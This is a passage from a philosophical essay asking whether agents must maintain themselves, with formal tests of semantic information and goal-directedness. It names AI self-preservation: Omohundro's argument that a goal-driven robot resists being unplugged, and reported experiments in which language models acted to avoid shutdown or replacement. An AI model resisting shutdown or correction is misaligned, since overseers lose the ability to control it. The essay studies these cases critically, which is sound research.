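There is also no natural limit to how far the scale can be widened. All known organisms descend from common ancestors through unbroken material connections, so by Saborido and colleagues' test they could all be stages of one organisation, which will continue whether or not this salmon spawns. If defenders of the premise can choose the scale after seeing what the goal is, they will nearly always find something whose survival the goal serves, and the premise will exclude almost nothing.

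The selection account explains the salmon more simply. Salmon swim upstream because ancestors that did so left offspring, and this history gives the behaviour a standard of success. Learning from rewards cannot fully explain the behaviour, because a fish that spawns only once has no earlier spawning to learn from. So if a salmon has the goal of spawning, some goals must come from selection, and Butlin's definition would need more detail about when selection produces a goal as well as a function.

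### A person who chooses martyrdom

A woman who could save her life by renouncing her faith might choose execution instead. Enactivists can reply that a person maintains a social or personal identity as well as a body, and that renouncing her faith would destroy that identity.

This reply leads to a dilemma. If her identity is the network of self-sustaining habits discussed earlier, she would preserve more of it by renouncing her faith than by accepting execution. Execution would end every habit she has, including prayer. Renouncing her faith would end some habits and damage others, but she could still work, see her friends and perhaps worship in secret.

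The alternative is to say that the martyr's faith alone makes her who she is, so that the woman who renounced it would be someone else. If the only evidence for this is that she would rather die, then whatever a person dies for becomes their identity, and no martyr could ever be a counterexample. A defender might have independent evidence, such as decades of practice that she has arranged the rest of her life around. That evidence would keep the reply from being empty in her case, but it would not help with a passer-by who drowns trying to save a stranger's child and had never thought about rescue before.

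Even the woman of lifelong faith stops maintaining her identity when she dies. If her memory lives on after that, it is because other people maintain it.

Both cases are consistent with the weak reading of premise 3. The salmon and the martyr stay alive by their own activity until they die, so they also fit the survival argument's conclusion. But on this reading it is unclear why a need to breathe and eat should give anyone a stake in spawning or keeping faith. Perhaps only a mortal being can care about anything, but that needs a separate argument. According to *Projection or encounter* (Hverven and Netland, 2021), Jonas's case for purpose in nature used metabolism to indicate which beings act with a purpose, and he also argued that evolution makes it implausible that only humans do.

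### A missile that succeeds by destroying itself

A guided missile also tests the weak reading. It turns when its target turns, and it destroys itself if it succeeds. Its parts would last for years in storage without any activity of their own. If it has goals of its own, premise 3 is false on both readings.

Defenders of the self-maintenance requirement answer that an artificial system's goal belongs to its makers. This is convincing for a missile that follows guidance rules its engineers wrote. Butlin would not call the missile an agent either, because it hasn't learned anything.

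Suppose engineers train the guidance program by reinforcement learning in a simulation, reward it for every hit, fix its weights and install it. By Butlin's definition this missile is an agent, and it can reach its goal only by ceasing to exist. The defenders can still say that the engineers chose the reward. But suppose the target in the simulation was always the hottest object in view, and on its first real flight the missile steers toward a bonfire instead of the aircraft it was meant to hit, correcting its course when the wind pushes it aside. The engineers didn't want to hit a bonfire, so if a goal explains the missile's turns, it isn't the engineers' goal.

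A defender can claim instead that the missile has no goal, only a mechanism that its training happened to produce. But DiFrisco could describe the bacterium in much the same way, as a mechanism that natural selection happened to produce. The defender then needs a reason to treat the two cases differently, and the obvious one is that the bacterium has to maintain itself, which is premise 3. Appealing to the makers' goals therefore defends the premise against the hand-programmed missile, but in the bonfire case the reply works only for someone who already accepts the premise.

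### Self-preservation as a means

The missile might still protect itself on the way, for instance by dodging an interceptor, because it cannot hit anything if it is shot down first. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made this reasoning central to debates about AI safety. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully, in part because they will try to protect themselves and acquire resources. His standard example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It cannot play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. He later condensed the argument into *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

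Suppose the robot will play 100 more games of chess and expects to win 60 of them. If someone unplugs it halfway through, it expects to win only 30. Preventing this will then look worthwhile to the robot as long as it gives up fewer than 30 wins to do so. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that nothing in a simple chess goal counts against harming the person who reaches for the plug.

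*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, rejects this way of thinking, which it summarises as the claim that an AI system's goals will always justify the means. That summary fits a robot that cares only about chess. A robot that also cared about obeying its owner might let itself be unplugged, if it cared enough. Omohundro's argument therefore shows that many goals give a system a reason to stay on, which other goals may outweigh.

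The survival argument derives an agent's goals from its need to survive, whereas Omohundro starts with a goal and derives a reason to survive. That reason can disappear. If a chess-playing robot's goal is that someone should play good chess, and a stronger program is ready to take over, the robot has no reason to resist being replaced. If its goal is to play good chess itself, the reason remains. A bacterium's need for food doesn't depend on any further goal.

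### Self-preserving behaviour in current AI systems

Some language models acted to avoid being shut down or replaced in experiments that Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research designed to bring out rare behaviour. Chin, who reviewed this work in August 2026, concludes that it doesn't demonstrate a drive to survive like an animal's. The behaviour has at least three other possible sources, each of which should respond differently to changes in the system or its situation.

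| Possible source | When the behaviour should weaken |
|---|---|
| The task | When the task is finished, or another system will finish it |
| Imitation of people and fictional machines | When the situation no longer resembles the examples in the training text |
| Training that rewards getting past obstacles | When developers train the system to accept shutdown |

Chin emphasises the first and third. An agent that is switched off cannot complete its task, as Omohundro argued. Chin also reports a suggestion from Palisade's researchers that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, by rewarding correct final answers, may teach models to work around any obstacle, whether it is a bug in a program or a shutdown.

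Imitation is plausible because language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who want to live and machines that refuse to be switched off. Chin describes follow-up work in which Anthropic trained a model on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI, reducing one kind of self-protective behaviour by more than two-thirds. This is some evidence that models learn their behaviour partly from how people portray AI, though it doesn't separate the effect of the stories from that of the principles.

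Chin also attributes the behaviour to incentives in the agent's environment rather than to "an inner will to continue existing". This contrast is too sharp. Chin reports that different companies' models behaved differently under the same conditions, and takes this as a sign that training choices matter. The difference must therefore lie in the models. Training may well have given some of them a lasting tendency to avoid shutdown, which could be dangerous whether or not they need to maintain themselves.

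An investigator can find out whether a system needs to maintain itself by asking what happens to it if it does nothing. A bacterium falls apart if it stops repairing itself, whether or not it has any idea that it could die. A language model that accepts shutdown remains on a disk, and its operators can restart it unchanged. Developers can also train away a model's resistance to shutdown without making it any less able to run, so a system can resist shutdown without needing to maintain itself.

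An agent could still take over its own upkeep as a means to another goal. The agent imagined earlier, which earns money to rent servers and store backups, might do this only to finish a long task. It would then fit the survival argument's conclusion, since it would preserve its code and memory through its own activity. But its goal would explain its self-maintenance, not the other way round, and it might stop paying for the servers once the task was done.

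## Formal tests that look for self-maintenance

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure how much a system's survival depends on its information about its environment. They destroy some of that information, leave the system free to act, and calculate how much its chances of survival fall. They call the information that affects survival semantic information. Syntactic information is any statistical correlation between the system and its environment, whether or not it affects survival.

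Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure depends only on how a system and its environment behave from some starting time onwards, not on how the system came about. They wanted it to work for synthetic organisms and things that never evolved, too. By contrast, some philosophers hold that a small black spot in a frog's visual field means "fly" because snapping at such spots helped the frog's ancestors.

### Measuring existence

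A researcher first divides the world into a system X and its environment, and chooses a period of time, τ. A viability function then says how far the system still exists at the end of that period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert normally use negative entropy:

V = −S(X_τ) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the states x that the system might be in at time τ, and p(x) is the probability of each. Viability is 0, its maximum, when the system is certain to be in one state, and −3 bits when it is equally likely to be in any of eight.

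They chose entropy partly because very few arrangements of matter are alive. They cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about 2 to the power of 46 million possible arrangements for every one that makes a living cell, so if an observer is very uncertain how the atoms are arranged, the bacterium is almost certainly dead.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system is alive, since a system can stay reliably in a dead state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could turn from one into the other without losing viability by this measure. They suggest instead using the probability that the system is in its viability region. This is more direct, but it requires knowing which states belong to that region, which is extremely hard even for *E. coli*.

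### Scrambling what a system knows

The basic test has three steps.

1. Let the system and its environment run for the chosen period, and calculate the system's viability at the end.
2. Start again, but pair each possible state of the system with an environment drawn at random, so that nothing inside the system correlates with anything outside it. Calculate the viability again.
3. Subtract the second result from the first. The difference is the value of information.

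Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the test with rocks, hurricanes and birds. Rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to crumble within a year, so a rock's information has almost no value. A hurricane needs a warm sea and cool air above it, but moving it to another place with both makes little difference over the next hour. A bird that has hidden food in a forest and remembers where is more likely to starve within a year if moved to a different forest.

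So the test separates hurricanes from birds, because both depend on a supply of energy but only the bird depends on knowing where to find it. The two were hard to separate using the free energy principle and several definitions of self-maintenance.

The value can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would live longer if it sensed nothing.

The full test doesn't show which information matters. To find out, Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider every way of making some states of the environment indistinguishable to the system. Each way preserves some number of bits and results in some level of viability, and the information/viability curve gives the highest viability possible for each number of bits preserved. The amount of semantic information is the smallest number of bits that keeps viability at its original level, and semantic efficiency is that number divided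 by the total. For instance, if an animal has 1,001 bits about its surroundings and only the one bit about where its food is affects its survival, its semantic efficiency is about 0.1%.

This version concerns the information the system has stored at the start. A swimming bacterium keeps sensing its surroundings, so for that case Kolchinsky and Wolpert instead scramble the information that flows in at each step.

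### A bird with two memories

Suppose a bird remembers two independent facts, each with two equally likely possibilities. One is which of two sites holds its food. The other is which of two trees lost a branch last autumn, which has no bearing on its survival. The bird survives the winter with probability 0.9 if it searches the right site and 0.1 if it searches the wrong one. Here viability is the probability that the bird is alive in spring.

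| What the bird still knows | Bits preserved | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 2 | 0.9 |
| Only where the food is | 1 | 0.9 |
| Only which tree lost a branch | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |

With no knowledge of the food, the bird picks the right site half the time, and its chance of survival is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. The value of its information is therefore 0.4. One bit is enough for full viability, so the bird has one bit of semantic information and an efficiency of one half. A bird that can tell only one of the four combinations of facts from the other three has 0.81 bits and survives 63% of the time.

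The result is less sensible if viability is negative entropy and the only states are "alive" and "dead". The entropy is 0.47 bits for the informed bird and 1 bit after scrambling, so the value of information is 0.53 bits. A bird whose memory always points to the wrong site survives with probability 0.1, so its entropy is also 0.47 bits. Its false memory would seem to be worth as much as the informed bird's true one, because it makes death so predictable.

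Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid this in their simulation by assigning the dead state 100 bits of extra entropy, reasoning that there are many more ways to be dead than alive. With the same correction, the true memory is worth about 40 bits and the false one about −40. The correction is reasonable for a body that rots, but less so for one that freezes or fossilises.

In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle with log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information about which one. Because the agent can eat anything within one place of where it stands, it gains nothing from distinguishing the three middle places. Only 1.37 bits are therefore semantic, an efficiency of about 0.6. Scrambling the agent's information about the food lowers its viability after five steps by 22.1 bits. An agent that moves away from the food also has 1.37 bits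 of semantic information, but this information has a value of −13.7 bits because it reduces the agent's viability.

The amount of semantic information thus shows how much of a system's information affects its survival, but not whether the effect is helpful. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, found a similar gap in measures of information flow. They proved that, in a simple control task, a system can't regulate successfully unless information reaches its output, but they also constructed pairs of controllers with identical information flow, one of which succeeds while the other fails. A thermostat wired correctly and one wired backwards are an everyday example of such a pair.

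### Programs that pay their way

Suppose a hospital pays for the servers of a program that answers medical questions expertly. If an engineer scrambles the program's information so that it mixes up patients and symptoms, its answers become useless, but it is still running at the end of the month because the hospital has already paid. A second program does the same work equally well but has to earn its own hosting fees, like the agent imagined earlier. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

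| Program | Chance of lasting the month | Chance after scrambling | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical program, hospital pays | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Medical program, pays its own fees | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Chess program, owner deletes it if it loses | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The two medical programs have the same knowledge, but that knowledge counts as semantic information only for the program that has to pay, so the measure doesn't track skill. To find out what the hospital's program is trying to do, an investigator would need a test for goals that doesn't depend on survival.

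The chess program is harder to interpret because its information has a high value even though its owner does all the maintenance. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test detects whether a system's existence depends on the information it has, which is close to premise 3 of the survival argument, but not whether the system secures its own existence, as the argument's conclusion requires.

They mention a variation that could help, which is to scramble the environment's information about the system instead of the system's own information. For example, an artificial pancreas worn by a person with diabetes measures blood glucose and delivers insulin. The device's information about the person keeps the person alive, so a researcher could scramble that. Similarly, if monitoring software restarts the hospital's program whenever it crashes, scrambling the monitor's information would considerably shorten the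 time the program keeps running. If a system scores low on its own information and high on its environment's, others maintain it.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a software agent on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers check. The protocol deducts a "metabolic cost" from the agent's account every cycle, and the agent counts as alive only while its account is above zero, its key is valid and its record keeps growing. In one trial on a test network, the agent ran under this charge for 168 cycles.

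However, Suzuki's agent spends money it didn't earn, so scrambling what it senses would probably make little difference to how long it lasts. An earlier project that Suzuki describes comes closer to the program that pays its own fees. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami built a self-replicating program on the Ethereum blockchain that pays for its copies by selling digital tokens of its evolving form. Because copies depend on sales, the program's line is more likely to continue when what it offers matches what buyers like.

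### How accurate does a forager need to be?

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the framework to a simulated forager. It moves across a field at constant speed, burning fuel, and dies when its tank is empty. When its sensor detects food, the forager turns towards it and keeps going in that direction until it collects something. Viability is the forager's average lifetime.

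Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding errors to the direction in which it turned. At a noise level of η, the error could be up to 180η degrees to either side, and each sighting of food gave the forager log₂(1/η) bits about the food's direction. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

The forager can tolerate small errors in aim because it picks up any food within a distance r of its path. If its sensor's range is R, it starts to miss food when the error can exceed an angle whose sine is r/R. In the main simulations R was four times r, so this angle was about 14.5°, which corresponds to a noise level of 0.08, or about 3.6 bits per sighting. The forager's lifetime fell steadily with less information than that but barely changed with more. A forager that turned in random directions would last about 40 or 50 time steps by the paper's formula,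 compared with about 750 for foragers with more than 3.6 bits.

The threshold was the same for four ways of searching for food, and it didn't depend on the forager's speed or how fast it burned fuel. It therefore depends on the forager's shape and sensor. Semantic efficiency is less robust. A perfect sensor would give infinitely many bits about direction, only 3.6 of them useful, so the forager with the best sensor would have zero efficiency. A modeller has to decide how finely to divide up the directions to get a meaningful efficiency.

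*The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) reports similar thresholds in models of oscillator networks and of Daisyworld, an imaginary planet whose plants help to regulate its climate. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), also about such planets, notes that using the framework in practice requires simplified versions of it. One simplification is to tolerate a small loss of viability. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), which simulates a cell that follows chemical signals, defines semantic information as the least information that gives the cell nearly its maximum viability. All these results come from models in which the researchers chose the agent in advance.

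### Searching for agents

Kolchinsky and Wolpert hope that their measure could also find agents nobody has identified. They suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. An investigator could then try different divisions of the world into system and environment, different periods and different starting conditions, and look for the combinations that score highest. They leave open whether to maximise the amount of semantic information, its value or something else.

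The search is enormous because there are 2ⁿ ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. It may also pick out the wrong systems. Suppose two birds live independently, each with one bit of semantic information about its own food. Treated as a single system, they have two bits, so a search for the largest amount of semantic information would rank the pair above either bird, and a whole flock above the pair. The investigator therefore needs a separate test of whether something is *one* system.

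Another limitation, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge, is that the search assumes the same variables belong to the system throughout. They leave growing systems for later work. Organisms exchange matter with their surroundings, so a fixed list of atoms would soon stop describing the same animal.

### Patterns that change their matter

Biehl (2017) addresses both problems in the doctoral thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* by starting from patterns that extend through time. A standard example comes from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell of a grid is either live or dead. A "glider" is a group of five live cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. After a while, it occupies none of its original cells, so anyone who had defined it as a particular set of cells would lose track of it.

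Biehl therefore describes an entity by listing which cells it occupies at each moment and what state they are in. Not every such list is an entity, since one could pick unrelated cells from all over the grid. The further requirement is that every part of the pattern makes every other part more probable. To measure this, split a pattern into parts a, b and so on, and calculate

log₂ [ p(whole pattern) / (p(a) × p(b) × …) ]

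Biehl calculates a result for every possible way of splitting the pattern, and counts the pattern as an entity if the lowest result is above zero.

If a single cell starts live or dead with equal probability and never changes, the pattern "live at three successive moments" has a probability of 1/2, and so does each part of it. Splitting the pattern in two gives log₂ [(1/2)/(1/4)] = 1 bit, and splitting it in three gives 2 bits. The minimum is 1 bit, so the pattern is an entity. If a second cell is just as constant but independent of the first, the probability that both stay live is 1/4, the product of their separate probabilities. Splitting the pair into its two cells therefore gives 0 bits, so the two cells together are not an entity. By the same reasoning, two independent birds would count as two entities.

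The glider remains one thing although no part of it lasts, which is close to reading premise 4 as unbroken continuation. But the unchanging cell also qualifies as an entity, and it does nothing to maintain itself. Biehl accepts that an entity isn't necessarily an agent, since soap bubbles also have parts that make each other more probable. He goes on to define perception and action, but not the pursuit of goals.

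*Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) defines action. An entity acts at a given moment if a different entity could have been in the same place, in exactly the same surroundings, and then done something different. In that case, knowing the surroundings would not be enough to predict what the entity did. A purely random event would also meet this definition, so Biehl and Polani rely on the definition of an entity, or on a future definition of goals, to rule it out.

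Nobody could apply this test directly to a real organism, because there would be too many patterns to check. Even a grid of 10 by 10 cells over ten moments has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁴⁷⁷, since each cell at each moment can be live, dead or outside the pattern. Biehl calculated the entities only for systems of two binary variables.

### Boundaries that preserve themselves

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wanted a definition of a living system that could help people specify what AI should leave intact, including humanity as a whole. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he defines a living system by four properties:

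- It is a part of the world.
- It has a boundary that approximately separates its inside, or "viscera", from everything else.
- The boundary has active features, through which the inside affects the world, and passive features, through which the world affects the inside.
- The boundary and the inside together make decisions that perpetuate these four properties.

The boundary is a kind of Markov blanket, but Critch expects it to leak and measures how much. Infiltration is the information that gets into the inside and the active boundary without passing through the passive boundary:

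infiltration = I(next inside, next active boundary ; environment | inside, whole boundary)

Infiltration is the information that the environment provides about the system's next state beyond what the system's present state already provides. If an operator tosses a fair coin at each step and writes the result directly into a program's memory, infiltration is one bit per step. If the operator types the result into the program's ordinary input, infiltration is zero. Exfiltration is the corresponding flow of information from the system to the environment.

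Critch then describes the system by a decision rule, which gives the probabilities of what the system will do next based on the present state of its inside and boundary. If one rule keeps describing the system accurately over some period, little can have leaked in from outside, and the system can't have made choices that destroyed its ability to follow the rule. Critch takes this as the formal meaning of making self-preserving choices. He contrasts it with Friston's approach because he thinks organisms exist by continuing to function as decision-makers, not by minimising surprise.

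For the survival argument, the invariant here is the decision rule. A fixed rule allows for learning, since the rule can make the system store what it observes and act on it later, but it may not allow for everything that happens to organisms. Critch describes two single-celled paramecia that open their boundaries to exchange DNA, and says this respects each one's boundary as long as its own rule led it to open. But the new DNA could also change the rule. Nave would reply that a system whose rule never changes is a machine, however complicated the rule.

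The formal condition is also easy to meet. A stone has an inside and a surface, heat reaches its core through the surface, and the rule "stay as you are" describes it well for centuries. It makes no choices, so it never makes one that destroys it. The hospital's program also meets the condition, as long as nobody edits its memory directly. Critch can describe the hospital's contribution with a second rule for how the environment behaves, and the system survives only if the environment is hospitable enough. But even if both rules are accurate, they don't show whether the system or its environment is keeping the system going. Scrambling experiments provide at least some evidence about that.

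### Choices that decide the result

The period a researcher chooses can reverse the test's result. The bird's memory has no value over an hour, since no bird starves that quickly, and none over a century, since every bird will be dead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest periods between about 100 milliseconds and 100 years for people. For the hospital's program, the value is zero over a month but would be positive over three years, because by then the hospital would surely stop paying for a program that gave useless answers. The program's relation to its servers is the same in both cases. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) also stresses that the result depends strictly on when one measures viability.

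The score also depends on the starting conditions. The hurricane scored low because Kolchinsky and Wolpert moved it only to places with a warm sea. If the possible surroundings included deserts and mountains, scrambling would put many hurricanes over land, where they would soon weaken. Their position would then seem to be valuable information.

Researchers disagree about how much the system itself determines what counts as viable. Bartlett and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, call viability an emergent property of how an agent and its environment behave. In 2018, Kolchinsky and Wolpert wrote that it was "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". The 2018 description is more accurate for the models so far. The simulated forager's behaviour determines when its tank runs dry, but Sowinski and colleagues decided that an empty tank means death. *Which Structures Carry Information?*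 (2024) likewise requires a researcher to specify the organism and the criterion of viability before identifying semantic information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert think it may be possible to derive the criterion from the system's own dynamics, for instance by looking for states that the system enters and never leaves. This works better for birds than for programs, because an operator can restore a deleted program from a backup.

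The default criterion, which measures existence by low entropy, also assumes what the survival argument is supposed to establish, that a system exists by staying within a narrow set of states. Suppose a bacterium is equally likely to be in any of eight states, and a new gene lets it live in eight more. If it uses all sixteen equally, its entropy rises from 3 bits to 4 and its viability falls by one bit, although it has more ways to stay alive. Measuring the probability of survival avoids this penalty, but the researcher then has to list the living states in advance and would have left out the eight new ones. With either measure, the researcher chooses an invariant before the test begins, so a high score cannot be evidence that agents must have one.

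## Formal tests that look for goals and ignore survival

The scrambling test could not show the goal of the hospital's medical program. Four other tests leave survival out and start from a system's behaviour, but they use different features of that behaviour to identify a goal.

### Reaching the same target after a disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing that does the work and the thing it works on. A building site is one example, since the builders will replace a wall that someone removes overnight.

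Flint's simplest example is a program that computes √2. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

If someone changes the guess to 3 mid-run, the next steps bring it back down towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The basin does not include every starting number, although Flint writes as if it did. A guess of −1 leads to −√2, and a guess of 100 moves further away at every step. Flint accepts that every basin has an edge, and says that a system pushed beyond it "dies", although its parts may be undamaged.

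A ball in a valley meets the definition, and so does a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. A satellite doesn't, because a push leaves it in a new orbit. Flint also excludes a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle. The water starts in the target states and stays there, but a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return.

On this account, the ball and a goal-seeking robot differ in degree. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley can lift it over a barrier that would stop it from rolling. The robot is also retargetable, because a tiny change to its memory can give it a different target, whereas no tiny change will make the ball roll somewhere else.

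Flint calls an optimising system dualistic when one part clearly does the optimising and another part is what it works on. The robot and the ball form such a system, and an inspector who wanted to stop the process would know to switch off the robot. A tree has no such division. Flint also thinks there is generally no answer to whether one organ, such as the liver of a person who is earning money, is doing the optimising. The definition therefore applies to the whole system, whether or not anyone can pick out an agent within it.

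### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a system. A device description states how the system responds to each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. Let D be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged together, gave to the observed behaviour, and A the corresponding probability for the agent descriptions. If both kinds start out equally likely, then

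P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the previous move and the cell in front. In the agent descriptions, the triangle's goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as likely under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. When it ran in circles, the device descriptions fitted its path far better. Neither kind fitted a hundred random moves well, and the test gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device.

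A system can also be bad at reaching its goal and still count as an agent. On one path the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the agent descriptions still did much better than the alternatives.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss three cases informally. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws predict its curved path and a goal of reaching the ground does not explain the curve. A thermostat is nearly a tie, because its rule and its goal are about equally short to state. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose good moves without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal of winning at Go is short to state.

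The result depends on which goals the investigator listed. If the magenta balloon had not been on the list, the triangle's direct path to it would have looked much less like an agent's.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for acting, if their actions affected the world differently. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' approach, which looks only at what systems actually do, may count a rock as an agent if it happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because it does that job perfectly. The rock doesn't meet their own definition, since it would not change if the pipe were wider.

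In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will choose left in order to end up on the right.

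Experiments like this can also separate ends from means. If the experimenters make the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up, it no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice. Its position therefore mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails this test. If an engineer replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn on the cooler when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces once the weights are fixed. Under Butlin's criterion, however, a trained system like DQN is an agent.

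Kenton and colleagues recommend including a system's creation process when testing for goal-directed behaviour. But the test then no longer shows whose goal was detected. For example, a thermostat and its designers, taken together, adapt because the designers want to sell something that keeps houses warm.

### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. For a possible goal, they model a system that pursues it with some level of success but is otherwise as random as possible, and they choose the level that best predicts the real system's choices. The score is how much better this model predicts those choices than chance does.

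For one choice between two options, chance gives each a probability of ½. If the system takes the better option 90% of the time, the best model also gives that option a probability of 0.9, and the score is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln ½ = −0.095 − 0.230 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37 nats

The score would be 0 at 50%, 0.19 at 80% and 0.69 at 100%. Ten independent choices at 90% would give 3.7 nats, so longer tasks can provide more evidence of a goal. A system that always takes the worse option also scores 0.69, because it is just as unlikely to do so by chance. The score is always zero for outcomes that the system cannot affect.

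MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the region from one square to four, the score of the best policy for that goal fell from 37.8 nats to 18.9, since reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying. They also used a program to search for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, and the resulting score stayed between about 32 and 35. This kind of test can correctly detect that a system has a goal but misidentify the goal. Here, the agent always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better than the real one.

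The choice of outcomes matters even more, because any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes. An investigator would have to look at the text's effects, such as whether a program passes its tests.

### Measurements on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities to achieve a given goal:

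GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to choose two simulated blocks from a set and build the tallest tower it could. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained random error. The researchers also asked it to estimate the height of a single block in a separate task, and used its errors there to calculate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully when building. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the model could average 17 cm, and its towers actually average 16.5 cm. It gained 1.5 cm over random pairs out of a possible 2 cm, so its GD is 0.75.

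Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Other tasks required the models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the simulation replaced 20% of the models' actions with random ones and interrupted the models with passages from Wikipedia. Most models scored below 1 for goal-directedness (GD), often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Prompts that encouraged the models helped only a little.

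These models are now old, so their scores are no guide to current agents. The method also has a limit that better models won't remove, because the researchers supply the goal. A model that does badly because it is pursuing some other goal will look as if it isn't trying.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the conditions more systematically. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, navigate 300 grids of different sizes and wall densities, ten times each. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with denser walls. They then rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start with the goal, which leaves the task equally hard. None of these changes significantly affected its performance.

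Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Where two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% on the same grids without a key.

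The model's movements alone don't clearly show whether it had a second goal of collecting keys or had just learned that keys are usually useful. Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly matched this map. Such evidence can help explain mistakes. A model that steps away from the goal because its map is wrong may be as goal-directed as one that steps towards it.

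### Does the verdict depend on the observer?

Each of these tests requires the investigator to choose something, such as the boundary of the system, the list of goals or the variables to measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general thesis in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They adapt Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency, splitting it into four conditions, and argue that each depends on a frame of reference.

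| Condition | What the investigator has to choose |
|---|---|
| The system is an individual | Where to draw the boundary, for example whether a person's walking stick is part of the person |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causes to include in the model |
| It has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful, since one could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count as adapting |

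A policy with fixed weights illustrates the last condition. One investigator may say that it adapts because it responds differently to different inputs, while another may say that it never adapts because it always gives the same response to the same input.

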